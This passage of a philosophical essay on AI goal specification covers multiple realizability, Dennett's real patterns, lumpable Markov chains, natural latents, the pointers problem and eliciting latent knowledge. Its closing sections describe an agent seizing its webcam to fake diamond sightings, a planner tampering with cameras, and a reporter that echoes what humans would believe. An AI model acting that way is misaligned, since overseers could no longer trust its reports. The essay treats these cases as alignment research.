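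Both views are compatible with the existence argument from supervenience. Even on the stronger view, every instance of a higher-level kind has a physical realizer that guarantees it, so some function of the microstate tracks the kind. The weaker view is already enough to make that function hard to specify.

### How different the realizers are

The case against a short definition depends on the realizers being very different from one another, and several philosophers doubt that they are. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but Block argues that a real thinker needs more structure than a teacup has. Laws of nature therefore limit the ways to make a thinker, and these limits make thinkers more alike. Block calls this the Disney Principle. He guesses, for instance, that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could think. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design also push realizers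 toward similar solutions. Any eye, for example, has to bring light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information the light carries, and only some materials are transparent enough for that.

Limits of this kind would help a designer avoid including things that don't belong to a kind. If Block's guess is right, a goal could safely exclude a cloud of gas from the thinkers. These limits help less with avoiding the omission of things that do belong, because "not entirely gas" rules out very little and doesn't define a thinker. Block himself expects selection to produce similar designs more often than similar materials.

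Rosenberg (2001) draws the opposite conclusion from natural selection. He argues that it makes multiple realization ubiquitous in the subject matter of every special science, and that in the long run it leaves the realizers with causal differences large enough to interfere with laws. Selection favors structures that have the right effects, regardless of how they produce them. Both conclusions could be right about different kinds. The physical demands on an eye are strict, whereas almost anything durable and hard to copy has served as money.

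In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale object that the standard examples describe psychological states and brains at different levels of detail. Philosophers describe hunger loosely enough that an octopus and a human can both have it, but describe the brains so finely that no two match. If the brains were described as loosely as the hunger, they might match too, and if the hunger were described as finely as the brains, octopus hunger and human hunger might turn out to be different psychological states. Bechtel and Mundale also note that neuroscientists have long compared brains across species to find out what each region does. Work on the visual system of monkeys could hardly have guided work on humans if the two species realized vision in unrelated ways.

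In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro set a stricter test for what counts as multiple realization. Two things realize a kind in different ways only if they differ in the features that make them members of it. Corkscrews that pull by different mechanisms might qualify, but corkscrews that differ only in color don't, because color has nothing to do with pulling corks. They find that many supposed cases in psychology fail the test, and conclude that multiple realization is less common than philosophers have assumed.

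If these replies are right, a goal about existing animals may need only a few clauses for each mental state. But the replies concern the step from psychology to neuroscience, and "neuron" and "visual cortex" are not terms of physics either. A looser description of brains would also probably define them by what their parts do, and those roles would still have to be stated in physical terms. And even if few realizers have been found so far, someone could build new ones.

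### What survives

Sober (1999) gives another reply in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*. He accepts that realizers vary but questions what follows from it. He takes reductionism to include the claims that physics can explain every single event that the special sciences can explain, and that it can explain all their laws. Many philosophers think that multiple realizability refutes both claims. In an example from Putnam (1975), a rigid round peg one inch across won't pass through a square hole whose diagonal is one inch. A geometric explanation covers pegs of wood, metal and glass, while an explanation from the particles of a particular peg covers only that peg. Putnam thought this made the second explanation a very poor one. Sober distinguishes an explanation's value from its truth. People may well prefer the more general explanation, but their preference doesn't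 make the one in terms of particles false.

This reply suits a designer, who wants correct classifications and doesn't need insight. A function that computes from particle positions whether a peg will pass through a hole is good enough, even if nobody would learn anything from reading it. The difficulty is writing such a function for a kind that can be physically realized in too many ways to list.

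A kind that takes a very long list to define can also have a short rule. In the strip of ten cells, 512 of the 1,024 microstates belong to the kind "even number of live cells". No partial description is enough to place a microstate in the kind, because even when nine cells are fixed, the tenth can make the total odd or even. A definition that joins partial or complete descriptions with "or" therefore needs 512 entries, each specifying all ten cells. For a strip of 100 cells, it would need 2⁹⁹ entries, about 6 × 10²⁹. But the rule "the number of live cells is even" defines the kind for a strip of any length.

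The role definition of a glider gun makes the same point less artificially, since one sentence covers endlessly many patterns. So the argument from multiple realizability does not prove that a kind with endlessly varied realizers has no short physical definition, and it certainly doesn't prove that no function exists. It does rule out the short definitions that reductionists usually looked for, which specify what the members are made of or how their parts are arranged. Any short definition of money would have to work differently, most likely through what people do with it. The designer would then need physical definitions of "people" and of what it is to accept a payment.

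### Value terms

Some philosophers make a stronger claim about terms such as "cruel" and "courageous". In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell grants that the value of an act supervenes on the facts that science describes, but argues that the acts people correctly call cruel may have nothing in common at that lower level. Someone who did not share the community's concerns could study many cruel acts, described without value terms, and still be unable to tell whether a new act was cruel. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of value terms. If value terms are shapeless, a physical goal can't capture cruelty by finding the physical pattern in cruel acts, because those acts share no such pattern.

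Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn a value term from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, largely in agreement with one another. If the examples had no pattern in common at the level of ordinary description, learners would have nothing to pick up, and their agreement would have no explanation. So there must be a pattern, even if nobody can put it into words. This resembles the reason given earlier for thinking that "frog" has a manageable description.

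In the ten-cell example, suppose a learner is told the correct yes-or-no answer for 100 of the 1,024 microstates. These answers still fit 2⁹²⁴ functions. For any unseen microstate, exactly half of those functions return 1 and half return 0, so the examples alone give no guidance about a new case. A learner who confidently classifies new cases must already be inclined to generalize in some ways and not others, and two learners who reliably agree about new cases must have similar inclinations.

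Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that the use of a value term has a finite basis. A human learner is a finite physical system, so "whatever a person with this brain and upbringing would call cruel" is a physical condition with a finite description. But that description includes the learner, and an outsider with different inclinations who looks only at the acts might see no pattern, as McDowell claimed. The description could also be enormous, since it might have to specify much of a human brain.

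The reply also concerns what speakers would say about a case, and speakers can be wrong. They may fail to notice an unfamiliar kind of cruelty, or agree on a mistaken verdict. A goal built from their verdicts would track "cruel" only as far as the verdicts are correct. So the argument gives a designer some reason to expect that a usable function exists, but little reason to expect that it is short or mentions only the acts themselves.

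### The same problem in an agent that revises its model

Pärnpuu's 2016 thesis applies this literature to ontology identification, where an agent learns a more detailed model of the world and has to restate its old goal in the new model's terms. Pärnpuu sorts these changes of model by difficulty. In the easiest cases, a bridge law connects the old category to a new one, as with heat and the motion of molecules. In the hardest, the two models are incommensurable, meaning that their concepts have no logical connection at all. Multiple realizability is an intermediate case, in which one category in the old model corresponds to many in the new one, and a simple bridge law can't ensure that the agent ends up with the right concept.

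Pärnpuu's examples of the middle case are pain and inherited traits. Two people burned by the same heat are both in pain, though the activity in their brains differs, and different combinations of genes can produce the same eye color. The agent should recognize that the instances of each belong together, and Pärnpuu suggests three ways it might.

The agent could go by behavior and other observable facts. This works for blue eyes because anyone can see them. Pärnpuu concedes that it can fail badly for mental states, since philosophers have given strong reasons to reject the view that these states are just patterns of behavior.

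It could also compare the candidate categories in the new model and keep whichever one explains the situation best, or makes the system most robust or effective. Pärnpuu notes that this requires complete knowledge of the environment. An agent that knows of only one genetic route to blue eyes would not realize that blue eyes are multiply realizable. The category that explains the most may also differ from the one the goal was about. Human pain might well predict human behavior better than pain in general does. An agent that adopted it for that reason would stop counting pain in octopuses, and its predictions about people would not reveal the mistake.

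The remaining proposal is for the agent to understand the theories behind both models. Pärnpuu expects that a general solution would need this and regards it as extremely difficult, but does not explain how to give an agent such understanding or how a designer could check for it. Pärnpuu accepts that the other two methods can reduce errors but can't guarantee that the agent will keep pursuing its original goal.

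## The case that higher-level kinds are patterns found in the physics

People who take the third position can grant that pain, money and computers have endlessly varied realizers, but they deny that a goal has to list them. They think the realizers share a pattern that a goal can refer to, as the one-sentence definition of a glider gun does. This helps a designer only if there is some test for whether a pattern is really there, because any collection of microstates forms a pattern of some sort.

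### Patterns that help with prediction

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test based on compression. His examples are pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program fills each row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which makes five black bars. Random noise then flips some of the dots.

Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A message that gives the rule and then lists the exceptions can be shorter. If the noise flipped nine dots, it takes about ten bits to locate each one, so the exceptions take about 90 bits. If the noise flipped a quarter of the dots, even the best code takes about 730 bits for the exceptions, which is still fewer than 900. If it flipped half of them, giving the rule doesn't shorten the message, and the picture looks like pure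 noise. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

Manolo Martínez and a co-author have since derived a similar criterion from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. A designer can show that a pattern compresses the data, but no procedure can compute this length for all data, so the designer can't in general show that no better pattern exists.

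Dennett applies the same idea to the Game of Life. Nothing in Life moves at the level of cells, which only switch on and off. But someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict, without computing any cells, that an "eater" will destroy an approaching glider in four ticks and then repair itself. The prediction occasionally fails because stray debris gets in the way. Higher-level prediction avoids far more computation for a chess-playing computer built in Life, which would take trillions of cells. An observer who realizes it is playing chess can predict its next move by working out which move is best.

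Wallace (2011), in *Decoherence and Ontology*, turns this into a general rule about what exists, which he calls Dennett's criterion. A macroscopic object is a pattern, and whether the pattern is a real thing depends on how well theories that include it predict and explain. Wallace's example is the tigers in an Indian national park. Predicting how they hunt from the motions of molecules would mean solving about 10³⁵ equations at once. Even a perfect simulation would only reproduce the park, without explaining anything that happens there. Zoologists do much better with a theory of tigers, deer and camouflage, at the cost of occasional errors. By Dennett's criterion this is enough to make tigers real, even though no tiger appears among the basic items of physics. (Wallace's larger aim is to defend the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the "worlds" are patterns too, but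 the point about tigers doesn't depend on it.)

The criterion is meant for deciding what exists, but a designer needs something more precise. Wallace accepts that patterns can have blurred edges. Vibrations in a crystal, for example, behave like particles if they last long enough, but there is no exact lifetime below which they stop counting as particle-like. He is right that this doesn't make them unreal, any more than a mountain is unreal because nobody can say exactly where it ends. But a goal written in terms of physics has to assign a number to every microstate, including the borderline ones, so the designer would have to add a boundary that the pattern lacks.

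Dennett also allows that one set of data may contain two real patterns that conflict. He imagines Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behavior well, though each leaves as noise some of what the other predicts. The theories might make different predictions about whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which theory describes her real beliefs, and that an observer can only choose between them on practical grounds. Two designers could likewise write goals that are both based on real patterns but conflict in the case that matters most.

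Finding the pattern is a further problem. Wallace thinks that someone with unlimited computing power could derive all the tiger-level facts from all the microphysical facts about a tiger. But he denies that any algorithm, applied to a complex system, will reveal which higher-level phenomena to look for. Someone first has to think of describing the system in terms of, say, beliefs and desires, and can then discover that the description works. The philosopher James McAllister raised a related difficulty in the 1990s. Data contain a great many patterns, and if the world contains far fewer genuine phenomena, scientists need some way to tell which patterns are evidence of genuine phenomena.

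### Why different materials behave alike

Fodor admitted that he did not know why physically diverse things obey the same laws. Physicists do know why in one family of cases, and the philosopher Robert Batterman has argued that these cases show how physics can explain multiple realizability.

When water heats up in a sealed vessel, the liquid and the vapor above it become more and more alike, until at a critical temperature T꜀ the difference between them vanishes. Just below that temperature, the difference in density follows the rule

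density difference ∝ (T꜀ − T)^β, with β ≈ 0.33

Getting ten times closer to T꜀ therefore cuts the difference to a little under half. Carbon dioxide and xenon have different critical temperatures and different molecules, but β is the same for both. It is also the same for certain magnets, whose magnetization fades in this way as they warm up, and physicists call this shared behavior universality.

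They explain it with renormalization, a procedure that replaces each small block of the material with its average, shrinks the picture so that the blocks take the place of the original molecules, and then repeats both steps. The features that distinguish water from xenon matter less at each step, and the descriptions of the two fluids converge. The features that survive include the number of dimensions of space and the symmetry of the quantity that changes at the critical point. The calculation thus gives the value of β and shows that the molecular differences do not affect it.

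This bears on Kim's argument that kinds with very different realizers, like jade, are not projectible. Measuring β in xenon gives good evidence about β in water, because there is a physical reason to expect the two to agree. If something similar were true of pain, tests on humans would be evidence about pain in octopuses.

Nobody has a comparable calculation for pain or money. Even for fluids, universality covers only a few quantities near the critical point. It does not cover the critical temperature, which depends strongly on the molecules.

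### An exact condition and a worked example

In some simple systems, such as Markov chains, we can test exactly whether a class of microstates behaves as a unit. A Markov chain moves from state to state with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. If we sort its states into classes, the chain is lumpable for those classes when all the states in a class have the same total probability of moving to each other class. Someone who knows only the current class can then predict the next class as well as someone who knows the exact state.

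Here is a chain with four states and two classes, A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}. Each row gives the probabilities of the system's next state.

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | total to A | total to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.7** | **0.3** |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | **0.7** | **0.3** |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.4** | **0.6** |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | **0.4** | **0.6** |

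States 1 and 2 behave differently in detail; for example, state 1 can lead directly to state 3 but state 2 can't. But both have a 0.3 chance of leading to class B, and states 3 and 4 both have a 0.4 chance of leading to class A, so the chain passes the test. The classes form a two-state chain with its own law, and each class has two realizers.

Suppose the probability of going from 2 to 4 rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the probability of staying in 2 falls from 0.6 to 0.4 so that the row still adds up to 1. The chance of moving to B is now 0.5 from state 2 but still 0.3 from state 1, so the test fails. Someone who knows only that the system is in A can no longer give the right odds, and the system's past becomes relevant. If it came to A from state 3, it must be in state 1, so the chance of moving to B is 0.3. If it came from state 4, it is three times as likely to be in 2 as in 1, so the chance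 is 0.45.

This test doesn't depend on what an observer finds useful. Four states can be sorted into classes in 15 ways. Two of these, putting all the states together and keeping them all apart, pass trivially in any chain. Of the other 13, only the division into {1, 2} and {3, 4} passes for the chain in the table. So the probabilities alone determine the classes, and a computer could find them without anyone proposing them first. This partly answers Wallace's doubt about algorithms, though checking every division soon becomes impractical, since even ten states can be divided in 115,975 ways.

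The class {1, 3} fails the lumpability test, but a designer could still write a goal for it, because any set of states defines a function. Lumpability is a way to find candidates for higher-level kinds without a list of their members.

Most physical systems are not given as small Markov chains. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, extend the idea to processes with memory. Their model is software. When a computer carries out the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b and not on the state of any particular electron. They ask when a higher-level process in nature is self-contained in the same way, and they give three definitions:

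- A level is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the complete microscopic past does.
- It is causally closed if every microscopic difference that matters to its future already shows up as a difference at the higher level.
- It is computationally closed if the simplest machine that generates the higher-level process is a coarse-graining of the simplest machine that generates the microscopic one.

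They prove that informational and causal closure always go together, and that they also imply computational closure when each higher-level state depends only on the microstate at that moment. They also show how closure relates to lumpability. If we group all possible histories of the microscopic process by the predictions they give, the groups behave as the states of a Markov chain, and the process has causally closed levels exactly when this chain is lumpable.

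Exact closure is stricter than Dennett's criterion, which tolerates exceptions. In Life, for example, the number of live cells on the board is a valid coarse-graining, but it is not closed. Three live cells in a row become three in a column and keep alternating between the two shapes forever, while three live cells far apart all die at the next tick, so the current count doesn't determine the next one. A description in terms of gliders does better, but only on boards where nothing gets in their way.

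It is also too permissive. Suppose a system has a component that is pure noise, like a coin flipped again at every time step. Neither its own past nor anything else helps predict its future, so the level counts as closed. Rosas and colleagues identify such a level as trivial by looking at the machine that generates it, which has only one state for pure noise. Their method also merges levels that carry out the same computation under different descriptions, but it does not rank the remaining levels by whether anybody would want to protect them.

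### From patterns to natural latents

A bolder claim is the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. The *Natural Abstraction* page on the online forum LessWrong states it in two parts. First, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away is much smaller than a full description of the system, and these small summaries are the concepts people typically use. Second, a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same concepts. Experiments can partly test whether minds converge in this way.

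Wentworth explains the reasoning in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the AXRP podcast. A water bottle contains about 10²⁴ particles, but six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation. Noise wipes out most of the other information about the particles before it reaches anything distant. According to a result he calls the telephone theorem, in a world where things directly affect only their neighbors, the only information that stays relevant over long distances is information that is passed along almost perfectly.

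In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove theorems about a more precise version of such summaries. Suppose Alice and Bob have each built a model of the same world, and both models make the same predictions about two observable parts of it, X₁ and X₂. The models may still contain quite different latent variables, which are quantities, like the bias of a coin, that explain what people observe but aren't observed directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is also present, in some form, in Bob's model.

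Their answer uses two conditions on a latent variable Λ.

- Mediation: once the value of Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so neither carries any further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to work out the value of Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) gives an example. Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper and sends a copy of the green lines to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent over the two drawings. Anyone can read them off either drawing, and someone who knows them learns nothing about one drawing from looking at the other.

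### Why the theorem holds

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. If Λ satisfies mediation and another variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy over the same parts, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Informally, a redundant variable is something X₁ and X₂ have in common, and whatever they have in common must pass through the mediator.

The exact case with two parts has a short proof.

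1. Fix a value of Λ, and let p be the probability, given that value, that Λ′ takes some particular value v.
2. By redundancy, someone can compute Λ′ from X₁ or from X₂, and the two answers always agree. So the probability that both computations return v is p.
3. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is fixed, and so are the two computations. So the probability that both return v is also p × p.
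4. Therefore p = p², which means that p is either 0 or 1. Once Λ is fixed, there is nothing left to be uncertain about in Λ′.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest possible mediator, since every other mediator contains all of its information. It is also the largest possible redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts must be equivalent, because each determines the other.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's is any mediator, then by the theorem hers is a function of his, which is the result she needs. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, unless Alice knows something more about Bob's model, natural latents are the only variables with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since it counts as a mediator: once X₁ is known, X₂ provides no further information about it. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in that case, it must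 be computable from X₁ alone. Bob could also have used X₂, so Alice's variable must be computable from X₂ alone too. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

Real cases rarely meet the theorems' conditions exactly, but the theorems still hold approximately when the errors are small. Wentworth and Lorell measure these errors in bits, where a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. If the mediation condition is off by at most ε₁ and the redundancy condition by at most ε₂ for each part, then knowing Λ leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

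In a worked example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes the median, the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Beforehand, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median is only approximately redundant, because the second batch occasionally gives a different one. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. According to the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median.

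A rough calculation explains the 0.058. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of ½, which covers 6% of the possible range. The doubt there is about one bit, and 6% of one bit is 0.06.

Temperature is their main physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of the molecules in two well-separated chunks. Either chunk gives a very good estimate of the temperature. A chunk of a million molecules gives it to within about a quarter of a degree at room temperature. Once you know the temperature, the details of one chunk barely help you predict the details of the other, because molecular collisions quickly scramble those details. So temperature is approximately a natural latent over the chunks.

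A class can be lumpable without being a natural latent. In the four-state chain above, let X₁ be the state now and X₂ the state at the next tick. The class is closed, but it is not a natural latent over X₁ and X₂, because the system changes class too often for the next state to reveal the present class. Suppose instead that the chain changes class only about once in a million ticks and scrambles the states within each class in a few ticks. Then the state now and the state 100 ticks later almost always belong to the same class and have almost nothing else in common, so the class is approximately a natural latent over those two states. Wentworth and Lorell give the general version of this example, in which part of the state is almost certain to last while the rest gets scrambled.

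The redundancy condition can be relaxed so that each of X₁, X₂ and Λ only has to mediate between the other two, which is easier to check in data. Wentworth and Lorell suspected that whenever a variable approximately meets these looser conditions, some variable also meets the strict ones, with an error of comparable size. They published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred and Jeremy report finding a fatal flaw in that proof. A new proof appeared in August 2026, so a researcher who finds a variable that meets the looser conditions in a dataset now knows that there is also one that meets the strict conditions.

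### What the theorems leave open

Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days, and agree nine days out of ten. All four combinations of reports sometimes occur, so the only quantity that is always the same when computed from either report is a constant. A constant can't explain why the stations usually agree, so no variable meets both conditions exactly. The obvious approximations are also poor, since a constant misses mediation by 0.53 bits and a copy of the first station's report misses redundancy by 0.47 bits. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both parts and accounts for all the statistical dependence between them.

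The agents must also agree about the observables, and approximate agreement may not be enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel with a million bits of input and a million bits of output. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. By the usual measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, meaning that 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them of the other's view. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, and Bob's is empty.

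One could reply that Alice and Bob disagree about something important, so their concepts ought to differ. The post also finds a partial remedy, which is for both of them to build their latents by redrawing each part at random given the others. They then roughly agree about what each value of a latent implies for the observables, although the known bound on their disagreement gets worse as the number of parts grows.

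Even where a natural latent exists, it may not be the kind the designer cares about. Two tissue samples from the same frog share its genome, its age, its temperature, any infection it has, and whether it is alive. A natural latent over the samples has to include all of this, because anything left out would still correlate them. If each sample alone reveals whether the frog is alive, then by the theorem the latent determines it too. The designer still has to specify which function of the latent is "alive", which is easier than starting from particles but is the same sort of task.

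The theorems also assume a choice of parts, and different parts have different latents. In a forum comment, Adragna points out that every subset of a collection of dogs has its own shared features. The three-legged grey dogs, for example, share whatever all dogs share and a little more. Twenty dogs have over a million subsets, and the mathematics doesn't single out "dog" as the one to use.

It is also not obvious what makes two latents instances of a single kind. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* starts from this question. Redness may be a natural latent over the parts of a marker and also over the parts of a car, but something further has to make it the same redness in both. A goal about organisms would need an answer to this question, since it has to cover frogs that share no parts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* acknowledges that natural latents are a basic tool, and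 predicts that everyday concepts like "car" and "tree" will turn out to be more complicated structures built from several of them.

### A goal stated through a natural latent

Temperature shows what such a goal would look like. Let m be the microstate of a box of gas, and let x₁(m) be the part of it that describes one chunk. The designer wants the gas at 300 kelvin, which is close to room temperature. The goal could be

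U(m) = −(f₁(x₁(m)) − 300)²

where f₁ uses the bridge law between temperature and mean kinetic energy to work out the chunk's temperature. The value is highest, at zero, when the temperature is exactly 300.

The more interesting version needs no bridge law. The designer specifies two chunks and a goal of the form U(m) = u(Λ(m)), where Λ is "the natural latent over these chunks" and u scores each of its values. This works much like Lewis's role definitions. The two conditions that define a natural latent are the role, and finding what fills it is a calculation in physics. Ties between candidates were a difficulty for Lewis, but they largely don't matter here, because any two candidates that fit exactly are equivalent.

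Natural latents are equivalent only up to relabeling, though. If temperature is a natural latent, then so is one divided by the temperature, or any other quantity that changes whenever the temperature does. So the conditions don't determine which value of Λ corresponds to 300 kelvin. The designer has to fix the scale another way, such as by pointing to a reference box of gas and giving the highest score to whatever value Λ has there.

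Independence is also defined only relative to a probability distribution over microstates, which the microstate alone doesn't include. Statistical mechanics provides a distribution for a gas in equilibrium, but a pond has no standard one, so the designer would have to choose one or rely on somebody's model. The choice of chunk also starts to matter once a system acts on the goal. In equilibrium f₁ and f₂ give nearly the same value, but a system that scores well by heating chunk 1 has no reason to heat chunk 2.

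Money would be harder, but the approach has an advantage over listing money's physical forms. Suppose the two parts are the behavior of sellers in two distant towns. Sellers in both towns accept the same banknotes and refuse the same withdrawn ones, so whatever currently counts as money is part of what the towns share, along with their language and the season. A goal that used the part of the latent that corresponds to money would start to count bitcoin as money when sellers began to accept it, and would drop a banknote when they stopped accepting it, even if the designer had listed neither. But "seller" is not a term of physics, and the function x₁ has to pick out the sellers' particles from all the others in the town.

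## The case for specifying kinds through a learned model of the world

People learn to recognize frogs without learning any physics. Those who hold the fourth position want to give an automated system its goal in a similar way. The system first learns what people mean by "organism" from examples and language, and the goal then refers to the concept it has learned. Nobody has to define "organism" in terms of particles, but the designer has to find the learned concept inside the system and needs some reason to think it matches people's concept.

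### The objection to the diamond example

Arbital's page on ontology identification describes an agent whose goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Diamond seems a good test case because it is crisply defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. An unsigned critic in the comments argues that this crispness causes the trouble, because it tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and then say which part of it is diamond. The critic considers this approach an obvious dead end for realistic goals, and almost as obvious a dead end for diamond.

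The critic would have the system learn from its perceptions how words connect to the world. The page had warned that an agent told to consult its programmers might no longer know what a "programmer" is after its theory of physics changes. The critic replies that whatever process taught the agent the word can teach it again under the new theory, but that the agent's beliefs about what the word refers to would more likely shift along with its other beliefs. Six months later, the critic still thought the objection was serious and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had arrived at it independently.

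Pärnpuu gives two reasons for similar optimism. The first is that human brains keep their goals through many changes in how people see the world, so an artificial system should be able to as well. The second is that neural networks already sort data into categories that nobody can locate as separate parts of the network. Pärnpuu thinks the network's internal structure matters little if the sorting is robust enough.

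However, a network that sorts pictures of diamonds correctly may have learned only about pictures. Arbital illustrates this with AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which considers every computer program that could be producing its sensory input. AIXI's designers know what each program's output means, because it has to match the signal from the agent's webcam, but they have no general way to find diamonds in the steps that lead to that output. They could give the agent the goal of seeing pictures of diamonds, but it could achieve that by taking over the webcam. The critic accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the world is hard, but finds the diamond problem a strange way to describe the difficulty.

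### The pointers problem

John Wentworth gave a more general description in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, so their values depend on how the world is rather than on their own estimate of it. But people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so those values can't take a complete physical description as input. Wentworth concludes that the inputs are latent variables in people's own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which people infer from what they see and hear. The pointers problem is to say what, if anything, these variables correspond to in the world or in another model.

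Suppose a frog can sit in any of three spots in a tank, and a camera sends a picture of the tank to a screen. A robot arm can remove the frog and can tape a photograph of the frog over the lens. The system that controls the arm has a model with two variables: where the frog is (spot 1, 2 or 3, or gone) and whether the photograph is up, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 states. A person watching the screen has a simpler model with one latent variable, "there is a frog in the tank", and no photograph. In that model, the screen shows a frog exactly when there is one in the tank.

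The designer needs a function of the system's eight states that corresponds to the person's variable. Two candidates are "the frog is in spot 1, 2 or 3" and "the screen shows a frog".

| Frog | Photograph | Number of states | "In spot 1, 2 or 3" | "Screen shows a frog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the tank | down | 3 | yes | yes |
| gone | down | 1 | no | no |
| in the tank | up | 3 | yes | yes |
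| gone | up | 1 | **no** | **yes** |

The person cares about the first candidate, but the two candidates agree in seven of the eight states, so the person's answers in those states are no evidence for one over the other. In the eighth state, the person would look at the screen and give the wrong answer.

In this case a good translation exists and the difficulty is choosing it, but other variables have no good translation. Suppose the person also believes that a spirit lives in the tank, that ripples show it is upset, and that it should be kept calm. In the system's model, a pump makes the ripples. "The spirit is calm" could translate to "the water is still" or to "the pump is off", and these differ when the pump is running under a cover that damps the ripples. Neither is what the person meant, and studying the tank more closely won't produce a better translation, because there is no spirit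 in it.

Wentworth makes the same point with the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. A system that adopts this person's model will predict badly. In the tank, it would mistake the photograph for a frog. But if the system uses a better model, that model may contain nothing the person's values apply to. Improving the system's model doesn't remove this dilemma, because the mismatch comes from the person's model, which the designer can't choose.

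Pärnpuu also discusses goals of this sort, such as a request to find the sister of someone who has no sister. Another example is a devout Christian who stops believing in God. She may keep helping the poor, now for the common good, and give up other things she used to do for religious reasons. What she keeps depends on what else she cares about. A system that had learned only what she used to mean by her words couldn't work out what she would keep.

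Asking people what they want can also mislead a system about their values. Wentworth imagines a system that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. Few of the pictures show it, so people rank that world about as high as an otherwise identical one without the genocide. When a news photograph of a mass grave does appear, they rank the world low, and the system may learn that people prefer mass killings to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's actions instead works only if they can predict the results, and a premodern person's model of the world may not include anything like genetic engineering. Observing people's behavior can also miss some of their values. Someone can value the happiness of strangers whom they can never affect, so none of their choices carry any information about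 it.

Wentworth thinks there is hope for some variables. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. This is the third position's idea of a real pattern, so the fourth position relies on the third here. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorems about natural latents partially answer the pointers problem, because they state conditions under which a variable in one model must also appear in another.

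### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, turned the choice in the tank example into a research problem. Its example is a vault that protects a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. A trained model, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A planner then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

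Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor's internal calculation must reflect the tampering in some way, or its prediction of the footage would be wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

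People can supply training answers only for cases that they understand, and two very different reporters give the right answers in all of those:

- The direct translator works out the answer from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each position in space, the translator can go through the positions, find the diamond, and check whether that position is inside the vault.
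- The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

If people never make a mistake, the human simulator and the reporter that the designer wants both have zero error on the training data. If people do make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies them.

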